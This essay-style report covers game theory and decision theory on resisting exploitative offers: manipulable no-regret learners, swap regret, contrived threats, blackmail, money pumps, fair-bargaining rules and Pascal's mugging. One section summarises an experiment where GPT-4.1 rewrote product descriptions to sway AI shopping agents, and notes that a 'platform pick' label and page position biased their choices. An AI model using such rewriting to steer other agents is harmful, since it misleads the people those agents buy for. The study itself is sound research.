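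A no-regret buyer who is free to pass can't end up much below zero, because passing every time would have left him at zero. The seller can therefore take almost all his gains from trade, but she can't keep draining his savings as a money pump would. Some of her offers are exploitative, since he pays $1 for something worth less to him, but over all 1,200 rounds he roughly breaks even or gains.

The scheme also depends on his bidding more than the item is worth to him. If he never does, the seller can let him bid 25 or 50 cents and charge whatever he bids, with the lower bid winning only after round 400. When the item is worth 50 cents, he switches to the lower bid as soon as it starts to win. When it is worth $1, he should switch then too, but he has already gained from the higher bid for 400 rounds, and the total gain from the lower bid catches up only in the last round. So he keeps paying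 twice what he needs to. The seller earns $350, less than before but more than $300. With other odds, a falling price can earn her many times as much as the best fixed price.

In *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers*, Cai, Weinberg and colleagues (2023) extended the main result to any number of mean-based buyers whose values are drawn from the same probability distribution. This is harder because the seller must identify who values the item most in each round and charge that buyer nearly all it is worth to them. Her auction runs in phases. In the first half of each phase, the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, which encourages honest bidding and gives the buyers good past results. In the second half, she adds large surcharges that use up those gains. Cai and colleagues describe the auction as fairly impractical and don't intend it as a guide for real sellers. They also found that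 the simple falling-price scheme isn't always best when several buyers refuse to overbid.

### Regretting each action separately

The buyer in the example could protect himself by comparing his records for different item values. When the item is worth 50 cents, he keeps paying $1 until the end, although he has already learned to pass when it is worth 25 cents. Braverman and colleagues describe a learning method that also keeps a buyer from regretting that he didn't act as he did when the item was worth less. If the buyer uses it, the seller earns at most what the best fixed price would bring her, plus an amount that becomes negligible per round.

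Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, found the corresponding protection for other games. They compare an opponent's payoff with the game's Stackelberg value. This is the highest average payoff she could secure by announcing how often she will take each of her actions and sticking to it, with the learner responding as well as it can. For the seller above, it is what she earns from the best fixed price.

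In the following game, adapted slightly from theirs, the opponent chooses the row and the learner chooses the column. The first number in each cell is the opponent's payoff.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The opponent would like to play Bottom while the learner plays Right. But if she commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Middle, and she loses 2. If she plays it half the time or less, she averages at most zero. The Stackelberg value is therefore zero.

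She can do much better by changing her behaviour over time. Suppose she plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500, against a learner that always picks the option with the highest total so far. The learner plays Left during the first half and builds up 50 points. After she switches, it keeps playing Left for 50 more rounds, until those points are gone. Middle would then be the best choice, but its total is far below zero because of the first 500 rounds. The learner therefore plays Right for the last 450 rounds, and she collects 900 points.

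The learner ends with zero, and no single action would have earned it more, so it has no regret in the ordinary sense. Yet it played Right 450 times against Bottom, and Middle would have paid 1 each time. Swap regret counts this kind of mistake. If *a*ₜ is the action the learner took in round *t* and *r*ₜ(*a*) is what action *a* would have paid in that round, then:

Swap regret = max over π of Σₜ [*r*ₜ(π(*a*ₜ)) − *r*ₜ(*a*ₜ)]

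Here π is a rule that replaces each action with a fixed alternative, such as "play Middle whenever I played Right". Ordinary regret covers only rules that replace every action with the same action. The learner's swap regret in this game is 450.

Deng and colleagues prove that an opponent can't get more than the Stackelberg value from a learner whose average swap regret goes to zero. The proof works by grouping rounds:

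1. Take all the rounds in which the learner played Right, and work out how often the opponent played each of her actions in those rounds.
2. If the learner has almost no swap regret, Right was almost the best response to that mixture, since otherwise swapping it for something else would have brought a large gain.
3. So in those rounds the opponent earned about what she would have earned by announcing that mixture in advance and having the learner respond with Right. By definition, that is at most the Stackelberg value.
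4. The same is true of the rounds in which the learner played Left or Middle, so it is true of the whole game.

A learner with only two actions doesn't need this extra protection, because ordinary no-regret learning already implies low swap regret. Nor does a learner need it when one side's gain is always the other's loss. The buyer in the earlier example has only two bids, but he chooses one separately for each of three values, so he has eight plans and the two-action exception doesn't apply to him.

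*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) shows the converse, that if a learner doesn't keep its swap regret low, an opponent can get substantially more than the Stackelberg value from it in some game. So a learner is impossible to manipulate in this sense if and only if it keeps its swap regret low, at least in games where both sides pick from a simple list of actions.

Many real dealings are more complicated because people have private information or make several moves in a row. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, defined a version called profile swap regret that plays the same role in a wide class of such two-player games. They also found efficient learning methods that keep it low, even though calculating how much of this regret a learner has had in a given record of play is computationally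 hard.

A learner that cannot be manipulated is still only partly safe. An opponent can always get close to the Stackelberg value against a no-regret learner, as long as none of the learner's actions is redundant. This value is the most she could get by committing to a strategy and letting the learner best respond. A threat can be such a commitment. If Alice commits to pressing her button unless Bob pays, his best response is to pay, and a learner with no swap regret will learn to do so. Low swap regret stops Alice from gaining more by varying her threats, but it does not deter a fixed threat.

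### Two learners and an alternating opponent

The protection can fail when several learners face the same opponent. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) is motivated by online marketplaces where sellers set prices by algorithm, while the owner watches them all and chooses the rules.

In their example game, two learners each pick 0 or 1, and each scores a point for matching the opponent's number. The opponent scores a point when the two learners disagree. Both learners use a standard method that guarantees low swap regret. Because they see the same history, they always have the same probability of picking 1, but they draw their numbers independently. The opponent does best when that probability is 50%, because the learners then disagree half the time.

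She can keep it there by alternating between 0 and 1. Neither number ever gets more than one round ahead, so the learners' probabilities hardly move. No fixed strategy works as well. If she favours one number, both learners come to favour it too and agree more often. If she tosses a fair coin each round, one number will get ahead by chance and both learners will lean towards it. By a rough calculation, they would then disagree about 48% of the time. The difference is small, but Collina and colleagues prove that an advantage remains however long the game lasts.

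A person would spot the alternation at once and score every time. The learners miss it because swap regret only measures whether replacing one action with another, such as playing 1 whenever they played 0, would have helped, and no such replacement would have. Each learner meets its own standard, but the opponent still gains by varying her behaviour.

Collina and colleagues also designed learning methods that prevent this when all the learners use them. In each round, the learners compute a Nash equilibrium of a specially constructed game, which is a set of strategies where no player would gain by changing only their own. The learners need to know one another's payoffs, but not the opponent's. If they could share secret random numbers, they could act as a single player, and the problem would reduce to the case of one learner. But competitors may not trust each other enough to do this, and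 regulators often restrict what they may share.

### What protection costs the learner

One drawback of aiming for low swap regret is that the agent takes longer to learn, which gives an opponent more time to profit. The usual method runs a separate no-regret learner for each action, which recommends what to do instead. The agent then chooses its probabilities so that following all these recommendations would leave them unchanged. With *k* actions, the bound that Hartline gives for average swap regret is 2√(*k* ln *k* / *n*) of the payoff range after *n* rounds, so the agent needs *k* times as many rounds as it would for the same guarantee on ordinary regret. With 10 actions, getting within about 3% takes 100,000 rounds instead of 10,000.

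Protecting several learners from joint manipulation can require a lot of computation. Finding a Nash equilibrium can take an impractically long time in large games, and Collina and colleagues show that no general method avoids this problem. Any fast set of methods that prevented joint manipulation in every game could also quickly find approximate equilibria in any two-player game, which computer scientists generally assume is impossible.

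Protection can be simpler in some markets. Collina and colleagues cite *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (2026) as part of a line of work on auctions where a fairly ordinary learning method is enough to protect the bidder, if he describes his bidding plan by how his value ranks among the values he might have had.

A learning method with guarantees against every opponent may also do worse against the opponent it actually meets. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2024), in *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games*, point out that standard no-regret methods can do much worse than other learning methods against opponents with particular aims.

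Perhaps the buyer should consider how the seller will react to him. Ordinary regret leaves out her reaction, because it is calculated with her prices held fixed. Policy regret includes it by comparing what he earned with what he would have earned if he had acted differently and she had responded. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) propose a measure of this kind in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*.

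But a buyer who considers the seller's reactions may pay more. *Robust Repeated Auctions under Heterogeneous Buyer Behavior* (Agrawal, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2018) begins with a crude scheme in which the seller asks for almost the whole value of all future items at the start and then gives them away. A buyer who looks ahead, trusts the seller and doesn't mind risk will accept because he expects to gain slightly, but a shortsighted buyer would refuse.

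Agrawal and colleagues then design a less crude mechanism that earns something from every type of buyer. In one version, the seller gets at least about 90% of the item's average value from a buyer with low policy regret. With an ordinary no-regret learner, she is guaranteed only about 9% of the revenue from the best fixed price. Like the offer to the coffee drinker who pays at the start, this one works because the customer thinks ahead, but this buyer doesn't expect to lose by accepting.

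Braverman and colleagues leave open whether a buyer might gain by being exploitable, but their example suggests that he could. A buyer with the better learning method limits the seller to a fixed price. If that price is $1, he gets the item in only 300 of the 1,200 rounds and gains nothing. The exploitable buyer gets the item in 1,000 rounds and gains $150, while the seller earns $100 more than she would at the fixed price. The exploitable buyer would lose this advantage if she used the full scheme that takes nearly everything. And if her fixed price were 25 cents, which earns her as much as $1, the better learner would gain $300.

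## Can an agent recognise an offer aimed at its way of deciding?

A buyer who learns from results can stop accepting bad offers without knowing why anyone made them, but only after losing money. To refuse a bad offer the first time, he must be able to tell it from a good one. Someone who chooses by policy must also be able to tell offers apart, because he wants to refuse the blackmailer and still pay the driver in the desert.

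### What would have happened without the threat

Courts face a similar question when someone agrees to new contract terms under pressure. *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings* (Elhauge, 2016) proposes asking what the person who made the threat would have done if no threat had been possible. If she would not have taken the threatened action, the threat was contrived, and courts should not enforce the agreement. If she would have taken it anyway, she was only giving a warning, and both sides can gain from a deal that prevents the action.

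One of Elhauge's examples is an American case from 1902. Fishermen agreed in San Francisco to work a season in Alaska for $50 each plus two cents per salmon. Once there, they threatened to stop work unless the company raised the $50 to $100. The company had invested $150,000 in a cannery and couldn't find other fishermen in time for the short season, so it agreed. The court refused to enforce the new terms.

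If the fishermen had been unable to make any demand, they would have kept fishing, because stopping would have cost them their wages and the fare home, and the company might have sued them. Their threat to stop was therefore contrived. But suppose, as Elhauge does, that another firm in Alaska had offered them $90 and they couldn't have paid damages for leaving. They would have left for the better pay whether or not they could bargain, so the same demand for $100 would have been a warning, and the company would have done well to accept it.

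The test matters to an agent choosing a policy because refusing has different results in the two versions. If the fishermen had known that the company would never give in, they would have had no reason to make the contrived threat, and the company would have kept them at $50. In the other version, the company would have lost its crew under the same policy.

Elhauge's test also separates the cases in the dispute over policies. The mechanical blackmailer would not publish information that would also ruin her if she couldn't demand money first, so her threat is contrived. The driver in the desert would leave the hitchhiker behind even if she couldn't ask for $1,000, so her demand is not contrived, although her offer is targeted.

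A threat can also be partly contrived. Elhauge discusses a supplier whose costs have risen so much that he would rather break his contract than keep selling metal castings at 50 cents. He demands 75 cents, although his rivals sell the same castings for 55. A demand for 55 cents could be a warning, but the demand for 75 is contrived, because he would have kept supplying for a smaller increase.

A victim may be right to believe a threat that is entirely contrived, so asking whether the other side will carry it out cannot replace this test. Making a threat can create a reason to carry it out, because backing down would damage the threatener's reputation or hurt her pride.

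The main difficulty is that nobody can observe what would have happened without the threat. The fishermen said they were stopping because their nets were defective, and the company had to judge for itself, in the middle of the season, whether that was true. The court later found otherwise, but Elhauge notes that some scholars dispute its findings.

Anger makes it harder to tell a threat from a warning. If the fishermen had been angry enough to leave even if it left them worse off, their demand would have been a warning. But people can fake anger, or work themselves into it to make their threats more believable. Elhauge therefore defends the legal rule that a threatener needs an objective reason, such as a better offer or higher costs, and accepts that courts will sometimes reject an honest warning.

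### The missing default

Nesov raises a more basic problem in *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”*. People call an offer blackmail if both of their options are worse than the default, which is what would have happened if the other person had done nothing. They call it trade if the default is worse than those options. But once the offer has arrived, the default can no longer happen, and the remaining payoffs don't show what the default was.

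Suppose Alice spends $500 preparing her threat to wipe out Bob's $10,000, and can then carry it out for free. For comparison, a plumber spends $500 getting to Bob's house, where a leak is about to do $10,000 of damage, and asks for $1,000 to stop it.

| | Bob pays | Bob refuses | She never came |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Bob loses $1,000, she gains $500 | Bob loses $10,000, she loses $500 | Bob loses nothing |
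| Plumber | Bob loses $1,000, she gains $500 | Bob loses $10,000, she loses $500 | Bob loses $10,000 |

If Bob considers only what can still happen, the two cases are identical, and paying saves him $9,000 in both. They differ only in the last column, which describes what can no longer happen. Nesov suspects that "blackmail" is just the word people use for demands they intuitively feel they should refuse. If so, the advice never to give in to blackmail leaves the hardest part, deciding what counts as blackmail, to intuitions that people don't understand.

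A commenter on the post suggests asking what the other person would do if she didn't think Bob responded to incentives. Alice would not make her threat, and the plumber would stay at home and let the leak cause damage. Elhauge's test gives the same answers. Another commenter objects that an agent who doesn't respond to incentives is not well defined, since it might choose at random, for instance, or give $1,000 to anyone who asks.

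The first commenter also points out that this test gives people a reason to become cruel. If Alice learned to enjoy ruining people, she could truthfully say that she would have pressed the button anyway, and her threat would look like an offer to spare Bob. As with contrived anger, Bob can ask whether she would have become cruel if she had not expected to gain from it.

A more practical test, suggested in the comments, is whether one wants to attract such people. Bob wants plumbers to know that he pays and blackmailers to believe that he doesn't. This test focuses on the effects of his policy, which matter more than the label. But he still needs to know whether the leak would have happened without the plumber, because if she loosened the pipe herself, she is no different from Alice.

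Elhauge defines the default by predicting what would otherwise have happened, without considering moral duties. Some people would instead define it by what the other person ought to do. A stranger who demands $1,000 to pull a drowning child out of a pond seems to be extorting money, even if he would otherwise have walked past. But Elhauge's test seems right for deciding whether to refuse, because refusing that stranger leaves the child in the pond.

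The wording of a demand doesn't help much either. Schiller, in *Is that a threat?*, compares a threat with a warning that a rope bridge will break if someone steps on it. Both are meant to change what a person does by pointing to a bad result, but only the threat adds a danger that wasn't already there. People can exploit the similarity to deny that they are making a threat. A friend who says "I'm going home" when the group chooses a film he doesn't want to see may be making a threat, but he can claim to have an innocent reason for leaving, such as having left the oven on.

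### What the other side stands to gain

An agent that can't work out the default can still ask what the other side would gain. If a threatener would gain nothing by carrying out her threat, the threat is probably contrived. With a sale, the agent can ask where the seller's profit comes from. The plumber can profit because stopping the leak is worth more to Bob than it costs her. But the boxes in the Adversarial Offer contain only dollars, so any profit for the seller must come from the buyer. The buyer can see this without knowing how the seller decides which boxes to fill.

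The question is less useful when the gain comes later, as it did for the seller who gave items away for 600 rounds. But it would also be a mistake to treat every such gift as a trap, and some people already refuse free money.

Nor does knowing where the profit comes from protect a causal decision theorist, who buys a box even though he knows the whole scheme.

Inspecting the seller may not help either. If a third party fills the boxes, as Oesterheld and Conitzer allow, the buyer could learn nothing about the contents even from a seller who answers truthfully.

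He could learn more from her sales records, which might show that three-quarters of the boxes people bought were empty. But that would also be true if someone had left three-quarters of all boxes empty at random. To tell the difference, he would have to open the boxes that nobody bought. If most of those were full, the contents were probably related to people's choices. He would still have to rule out that the forecaster relied on something else, as Cassandra did when she asked only about the contestant's course of study.

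### Predicting one's own choice

Even with perfect records, the buyer faces a circular problem. How good a box looks depends on what the seller expected him to do, and she probably expected correctly. So to judge the box by the causal calculation, he must predict his own choice.

Suppose the forecast is right 75% of the time, and its errors are split equally between the other two possibilities. If the buyer thinks he will choose box 1 with probability *q*, the chance that the seller expected him to choose it is 0.75*q* + 0.125(1 − *q*). Box 1 is full if she did not expect that choice, so its chance of being full is 0.875 − 0.625*q*.

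| His probability of buying box 1 | Chance that it is full | Apparent gain from buying it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87.5% | +$1.63 |
| 50% | 56.25% | +$0.69 |
| 87% | About 33% | About zero |
| 100% | 25% | −$0.25 |

Deciding to refuse the box makes it look worth buying, so a rule of refusing any offer that looks exploitative gives him no stable verdict, just as he had no ratifiable option.

Thinking harder doesn't solve this. He can't find out what he will do and then use the answer to decide, because what he will do depends on how he uses the answer. The agent choosing between a sure half and a reward for not being chosen reached the same contradiction when it assumed it knew its own choice.

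He can avoid the circle by asking instead how likely the box is to be full *if he buys it*. That probability is 25%, whatever he expects to do, which is enough to show that buying would leave him worse off on average. This is the evidential calculation again, so an evidential decision theorist needs no separate test for exploitation.

But the buyer can't tell from the answer that the offer is targeted, because he would need to know what the seller would have offered to someone like him who decides differently.

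### How much a trader could take from shoppers

If exploitative offers are rare, an agent may not need to recognise them. *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (Echenique, Lee and Shum, 2011) estimates how much money a trader could take from ordinary people whose purchases are inconsistent.

Suppose a shopper buys four pizzas and one tub of ice cream when a pizza costs $2 and a tub costs $1. Later the prices swap, and she buys one pizza and four tubs. She spends $9 each time, although the other basket would have cost only $6. A trader who knew her habits could buy each basket when it cost $6 and sell it to her when she would pay $9. He would make $6, a third of the $18 she spends.

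Echenique and colleagues looked for such patterns in the food purchases of 494 households at four grocery stores in a Midwestern American city. They grouped purchases from June 1991 to June 1993 into 26 four-week periods and found at least one inconsistency in 396 households. A typical inconsistency would have let a trader take about 6% of what the household spent on food in the periods involved, or roughly $12.80 from a monthly food budget of $213.

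Households had only about three inconsistent pairs of periods on average, out of 325 possible pairs, so a trader could not have collected $12.80 from the average household every month. By a rough calculation, exploiting three pairs would have brought in around $75 over two years, from a household that spent more than $5,000 on food in that time.

Even these amounts may overstate how inconsistent people were. The records gave shelf prices, but some shoppers had used coupons. Echenique and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that the households were consistent and only the recorded prices were wrong. Their test tends to miss real inconsistencies, but even when they assumed price errors only a fifth as large as the coupon data suggested, it rejected consistency in only about 5% of cases.

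The study also can't show how often anyone exploits shoppers, or whether the shoppers would notice. Its trader is "a fictional character", and the researchers take no position on whether such traders exist. *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (2024) likewise uses the amount a trader could extract to measure how far someone departs from maximizing a stable utility function. This amount indicates how vulnerable people are, and may be far from what they actually lose.

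### Competition and imitation

Competition is one reason vulnerable people may lose little. In *Safety in Markets* (Laibson and Yariv, 2007), consumers may have preferences that change over time and mistaken beliefs about what they will do later. A monopolist could exploit some of them, but competition between traders eliminates that profit. Suppose someone pays in January to lock up her savings, then pays again in June to get them back. A single bank could charge her heavily both times, whereas competing banks would undercut one another until their fees roughly matched their costs.

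The protection is weaker when trading is costly. In an earlier version of the paper, Yariv and Laibson (2004) found that losing sequences of trades then become plausible, but only for people who misjudge their own future behaviour. This fits the view that foresight protects people, although it didn't protect the coffee drinker, who dealt with only one trader.

Laibson and Yariv's result is a theorem about a competitive economy, so it doesn't measure how well real markets protect people. It also gives little reassurance to someone facing a blackmailer, because a blackmailer usually has no competitors. A seller has a similar advantage if no one else can forecast the buyer's choices.

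Competition may not help people who misjudge what they are buying, either. In *Money Pumps in the Market* (Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2008), potential buyers of a lottery ticket look at one person who already bought one, and buy if that person had a good experience. Suppose a ticket costs $1 and pays $1.50 half the time. Half of the potential buyers will meet a winner and buy a ticket, although it is worth only 75 cents on average.

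The seller doesn't have to lie to these buyers, and each of them has seen real evidence that the ticket can pay. But they miss how little they can learn about the average payout from one winner. Most people in the company-bidding experiments also failed to notice what was wrong with their bids. Someone who worked out the average would refuse the ticket, so the seller profits from the way these buyers decide.

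Rubinstein and Spiegler show that this kind of exploitation can take the form of speculative trade in an asset with no intrinsic value. Their model shows how it could happen in a market, but it doesn't measure how many people buy this way or how much they lose.

### Sellers who adapt to shopping agents

More direct evidence comes from experiments in which sellers adapted to automated buyers. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop where AI models chose one product from a page of eight. The buyers were Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all released in 2025.

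For each product type, Allouah and colleagues first recorded what a model bought in 200 trials, shuffling the positions on the page each time. They then picked one of the eight products at random and gave GPT-4.1 the page, the product's features and the sales figures. They asked it to rewrite the product's description to appeal more to the buying model, without inventing features or adding irrelevant keywords. Then they repeated the 200 trials with the same shuffles, so that only the description had changed.

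| Buying model | Average change in market share |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +2.7 percentage points |
| GPT-4.1 | +5.6 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +4.8 points |

The results behind the averages varied widely. The new description made no statistically significant difference in three-quarters of the combinations of product and model. In the rest, the gains were large, such as 23.6 points for a phone cover with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

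The effect of a new product description can depend heavily on the buyer. GPT-4.1 rewrote a mouse pad's description using sales figures from its own purchases, moving "non-slip" and "waterproof" nearer the front and adding the word "large". The mouse pad's share rose by 21.8 points when GPT-4.1 was the buyer, 5.3 points with Claude Sonnet 4, and 2 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash, though the last rise could have been chance. All three buyers had the same task and saw the same page, so the difference came from how they chose.

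The models did discount some sales tactics. In a separate experiment that assigned labels at random, a "sponsored" tag lowered a product's chance of being selected from 10% to between 7.9% and 8.9%. But an "overall pick" label from the shop raised it to between 19.9% and 42.6%, even though the label gave no information about quality. So the models treat an advertisement that has to be labelled with some suspicion, but they may not suspect a description in which the advertiser has only reordered the words.

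Telling the models about a bias didn't reliably remove it. When Allouah and colleagues instructed them to ignore a product's position on the page, products near the top kept most of their advantage. As with the causal theorist and the boxes, knowing about a weakness didn't stop it from affecting the choice.

The experiments show that a seller can adapt an offer to a buyer's way of choosing, but not that the buyers were worse off. The new descriptions were supposed to be accurate, and a clearer one might help a buyer find a suitable product. Most cases had no single right choice to compare the buyers' choices with. In this report's terms, the offers were close to targeted, but nobody showed that they were exploitative.

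The size of the effect in real shops is also uncertain. Only one seller adapted at a time, and it tried only once. Rivals who adapted too might cancel its gains, while repeated attempts might increase them. The results may not carry over to newer models either. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the final version, one fitness watch lost 25 points of market share even though the page hadn't changed. A seller who had adapted to the preview might have had to start again.

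## Fixed refusal or weighted suspicion, and the trades each one loses

An agent that can't reliably recognise an exploitative offer may still know roughly how common such offers are and how much harm they do. It can then protect itself in two ways. Fixed refusal means rejecting every offer of a suspect kind, regardless of the odds that a particular offer is exploitative. Weighted suspicion means discounting an offer, or accepting it only some of the time, according to how likely or how severe the exploitation is.

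### The break-even rule

Suppose a sound offer gains the agent *g*, an exploitative one costs it *l*, and the agent can't tell them apart. If the chance of exploitation is *q*, accepting is worth (1 − *q*) × *g* − *q* × *l* on average, and refusing is worth nothing. So the agent should accept only if:

*q* < *g* / (*g* + *l*)

If *g* is 10 and *l* is 40, the threshold is 10/50, or 20%. Suppose 5 offers in 100 are exploitative. An agent that accepts all 100 gains 950 from the sound offers and loses 200 on the exploitative ones, for a net gain of 750. Refusing them all would avoid the 200 loss but forgo the 950 gain.

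Even a poor warning sign can improve on this. Suppose 80% of exploitative offers expire within the hour, and so do 10% of sound ones. About 30% of the offers that expire that quickly are then exploitative. Refusing them forgoes 95 in gains but avoids 160 in losses, so the agent should refuse. If 20% of sound offers expired that quickly, the sign would still be four times as common among exploitative offers, but only 17% of the quick ones would be exploitative. Refusing them would forgo 190 in gains to avoid the same 160 in losses, so the agent should not refuse an offer just because it expires quickly.

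The agent can also try to reduce the loss. If paying in instalments limits the loss to 15, the threshold rises to 40%, and the agent can accept the quick offers in either case.

### When exploiters respond to the rule

So far the number of exploitative offers has been fixed. But exploiters who see that the agent accepts will make more offers, and other exploiters will join them. The next table shows what happens to an agent that accepts everything while the 95 sound offers stay the same.

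| Exploitative offers | Share of all offers | Agent's total gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 750 |
| 10 | 10% | 550 |
| 20 | 17% | 150 |
| 23 | 19% | 30 |
| 24 | 20.2% | −10 |

An agent that follows the break-even rule keeps accepting offers until the 24th exploiter arrives, and by then it has lost almost all its gains. Once it stops, the exploiters have no reason to stay, and the agent starts accepting again after they leave. The exploiters' share therefore tends to hover around 20%, and the agent does little better than if it had refused every offer.

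The agent can do better by accepting offers at random. Suppose each attempt costs an exploiter 10 and brings her 40 if it works. She will try only if the agent accepts more than a quarter of the time. If the agent is known to accept 24% of offers, she has no reason to try, and the agent still gains 228 from sound trades. That is much better than the 30 it would have left if it accepted everything and there were 23 exploiters. If there are only five, it should accept everything and gain 750.

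The cheaper an attempt is, the less often the agent can accept and still deter exploiters. If an attempt costs 1, the agent must accept less than 2.5% of the time, and it gains less than 24. If attempts are free, as sending an email nearly is, any chance of success attracts exploiters, so only fixed refusal deters them.

An agent that refuses every offer earns nothing, so fixed refusal is most useful for narrow kinds of offer that include few sound ones. Suppose unexpected phone calls bring the agent 10 sound offers a year, worth 100 in total. If a habit of accepting would also attract eight exploiters who cost it a total of 320, the agent saves 220 by never buying over the phone.

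A rule like this can look unnecessary because it deters exploiters. An agent that always refuses may get only one exploitative call a year out of 11. That is 9%, well below the threshold, so accepting seems better. But this rate only reflects how exploiters treat an agent that refuses, and the agent needs to know how many would call if it accepted. Advocates of choosing by policy reason about blackmail in the same way. If callers ignore the agent's policy, refusing deters nobody, and its records are a fair guide.

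### Accepting an unfair split some of the time

Yudkowsky has proposed a way to discourage unfair offers without refusing them all. He described an early version in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), which considers two agents who can read each other's source code. If they fail to agree, each gets 8 points. The first agent thinks a fair deal would give them 12 each, while the second thinks a fair deal would give the first 11 and itself 13.

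If the first agent accepted 11 while the other got 13, others would have a reason to adopt whatever idea of fairness suited them. But it can safely accept a deal that gives it 10 and the other 11. Both do better than 8, and the second agent does worse than the 12 it would have got from an even split. Yudkowsky advises accepting an unfair bargain only if the other side also ends up with less than its fair share.

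The 2013 post didn't mention probabilities, as Samin (2024) notes in *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*. They appeared later in Yudkowsky's treatment of the ultimatum game, in which a proposer proposes how to split $10 with a responder. If the responder accepts, they divide the money that way, and if he refuses, neither gets anything.

*Ultimatum Game*, an article on the website Arbital, describes the rule for a responder who thinks $5 each is fair. He always accepts $5 or more. If the proposer tries to keep more than $5, he accepts with a probability slightly below $5 divided by the amount she keeps.

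| Proposer keeps | Chance that he accepts | Proposer's average | Responder's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5 | $5 |
| $6 | Just under 83% | Just under $5 | About $3.33 |
| $7 | Just under 71% | Just under $5 | About $2.14 |
| $9 | Just under 56% | Just under $5 | About $0.56 |

The proposer can't gain by being greedy, yet the responder still accepts more than half of even the worst offers. To make greedier offers always earn the proposer less, the responder can widen the margin as the split becomes more unequal. In a version from *Game Theory Of Michigan Muslims*, the responder subtracts a tiny amount from an acceptance probability of 5/6 when the proposer keeps $6, and twice that amount from 5/7 when she keeps $7.

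Outright rejection of anything under $5 would discourage greed just as well, but it does worse when the two sides disagree in good faith. If the proposer honestly thinks that $5.01 is her fair share, a responder who follows that policy loses them both the whole $10 over a cent. Under Yudkowsky's rule, he accepts about 99.8% of the time. If she honestly thinks that $6 is her fair share, he still accepts five times in six.

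Honest disagreement about what is fair does make the rule cost money, though. Suppose some proposers offer $4 whatever the responder does, because they think it fair, and the rest offer $4 if that earns them more and $5 otherwise. The responder's average payoff then depends on how many proposers are honest.

| Honest proposers | Always accept | Reject below $5 | Yudkowsky's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
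| 10% | $4.00 | $4.50 | $4.83 |
| 50% | $4.00 | $2.50 | $4.17 |
| 90% | $4.00 | $0.50 | $3.50 |

The rule does better than outright rejection if any proposers are honest, but better than always accepting only if fewer than 60% are honest. This comparison makes always accepting look better than it is, because opportunists would soon start offering $1 to a responder who always accepts. The rule would then do better unless more than six in seven proposers were honest.

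A commenter on the 2013 post suggested a gentler method, in which each side gets what the other thinks it deserves. If the proposer thinks she should get $6 and the responder $4, and he thinks they should get $5 each, then she gets $5, he gets $4, and they give up the last dollar. Both do at least as well as under the probabilistic rule. But her share no longer depends on what she says he deserves, so she could say $1 and lose nothing. The method therefore fails against a proposer who has even a slight wish to harm the responder.

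How well the rule works also depends on how other responders behave. *Ultimatum Game* describes a proposer who can't tell which kind of responder she is facing. Most responders have a 70% chance of accepting $3, which makes the offer worth $4.90 to her. If more than one responder in 14 is a "dove" who accepts it 90% of the time, the offer is worth more than $5 to her. The other responders must then refuse more often to discourage her, so they lose trades because of the doves.

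Repeated offers are another problem. If the responder considers each offer separately, the proposer can start at $1 and raise her offer after every refusal. Suppose he announces that after one refusal he will accept only $5 or more. She can offer $1 first, which he accepts about half the time, then offer $5 if he refuses, and keep about $7 on average. Samin suggests refusing every early offer and applying the probabilities only to her last one. A critic replies that people sometimes improve an offer for honest reasons, such as learning something new, and the responder can't always tell whether the reason is honest.

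The rule saves most trades only when the other side would lose a lot from a refusal. Samin applies it to a game of Chicken where a fair agreement is worth 2 to each driver, a driver who never swerves gets 5 if the other swerves, and a driver loses 100 in a crash. The other driver can swerve about 97% of the time, because a 3% risk of a crash is enough to make the threat unprofitable. But when Alice threatens to press her button, she hopes to gain $1,000 and would lose only $500 from a refusal. Bob would have to refuse more than two-thirds of the time to discourage her, and would lose $10,000 whenever she carried out the threat.

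One objection is that a responder who refuses low offers is making a threat himself. *Isn't it a threat to reject unfair offers in the ultimatum game?*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, points out that he would take $1 if he had no hope of changing the proposer's mind, so by Elhauge's test his threat to refuse is contrived. Someone who never gives in to threats should therefore offer him $1 and ignore his threat. As *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes, extortion and bargaining over gains from trade have the same payoff structure.

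Some commenters say that refusing an unfair split is legitimate, whereas demanding $9 is not. Others doubt that anyone can derive fairness from the payoffs of the game. I think the second group is right, so the rule can stop people from profiting from an unusual idea of fairness only after someone has supplied an idea of fairness.

At least one person has tried the rule at work. *Probabilistic Negotiation* describes how the head of a risk-analysis team at a financial technology company told the boss that the chance of staying would be 100% after a top performance rating, 90% after an average one and 50% after a formal performance warning. The rating was average, and the employee stayed after a roll of a ten-sided die that the boss didn't see. A commenter warned that in most workplaces this would cause a lasting loss of trust.

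### A promise too large to ignore

The break-even rule has its own weakness, because an exploiter can raise *g* just by promising more. In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagines a mugger who has forgotten his gun and instead asks Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet, promising to return ten times its contents the next day. Pascal thinks the chance he will do so is perhaps 1 in 1,000, so the mugger offers 2,000 times as much. Pascal refuses again because he finds the larger promise much harder to believe.

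The mugger then claims to have magical powers and asks Pascal how likely it is that he could and would keep any promise, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. Pascal values his wallet at one happy day, and the mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days in return for it. By Pascal's own figures, the promise is worth 100 days on average, so he hands over the wallet.

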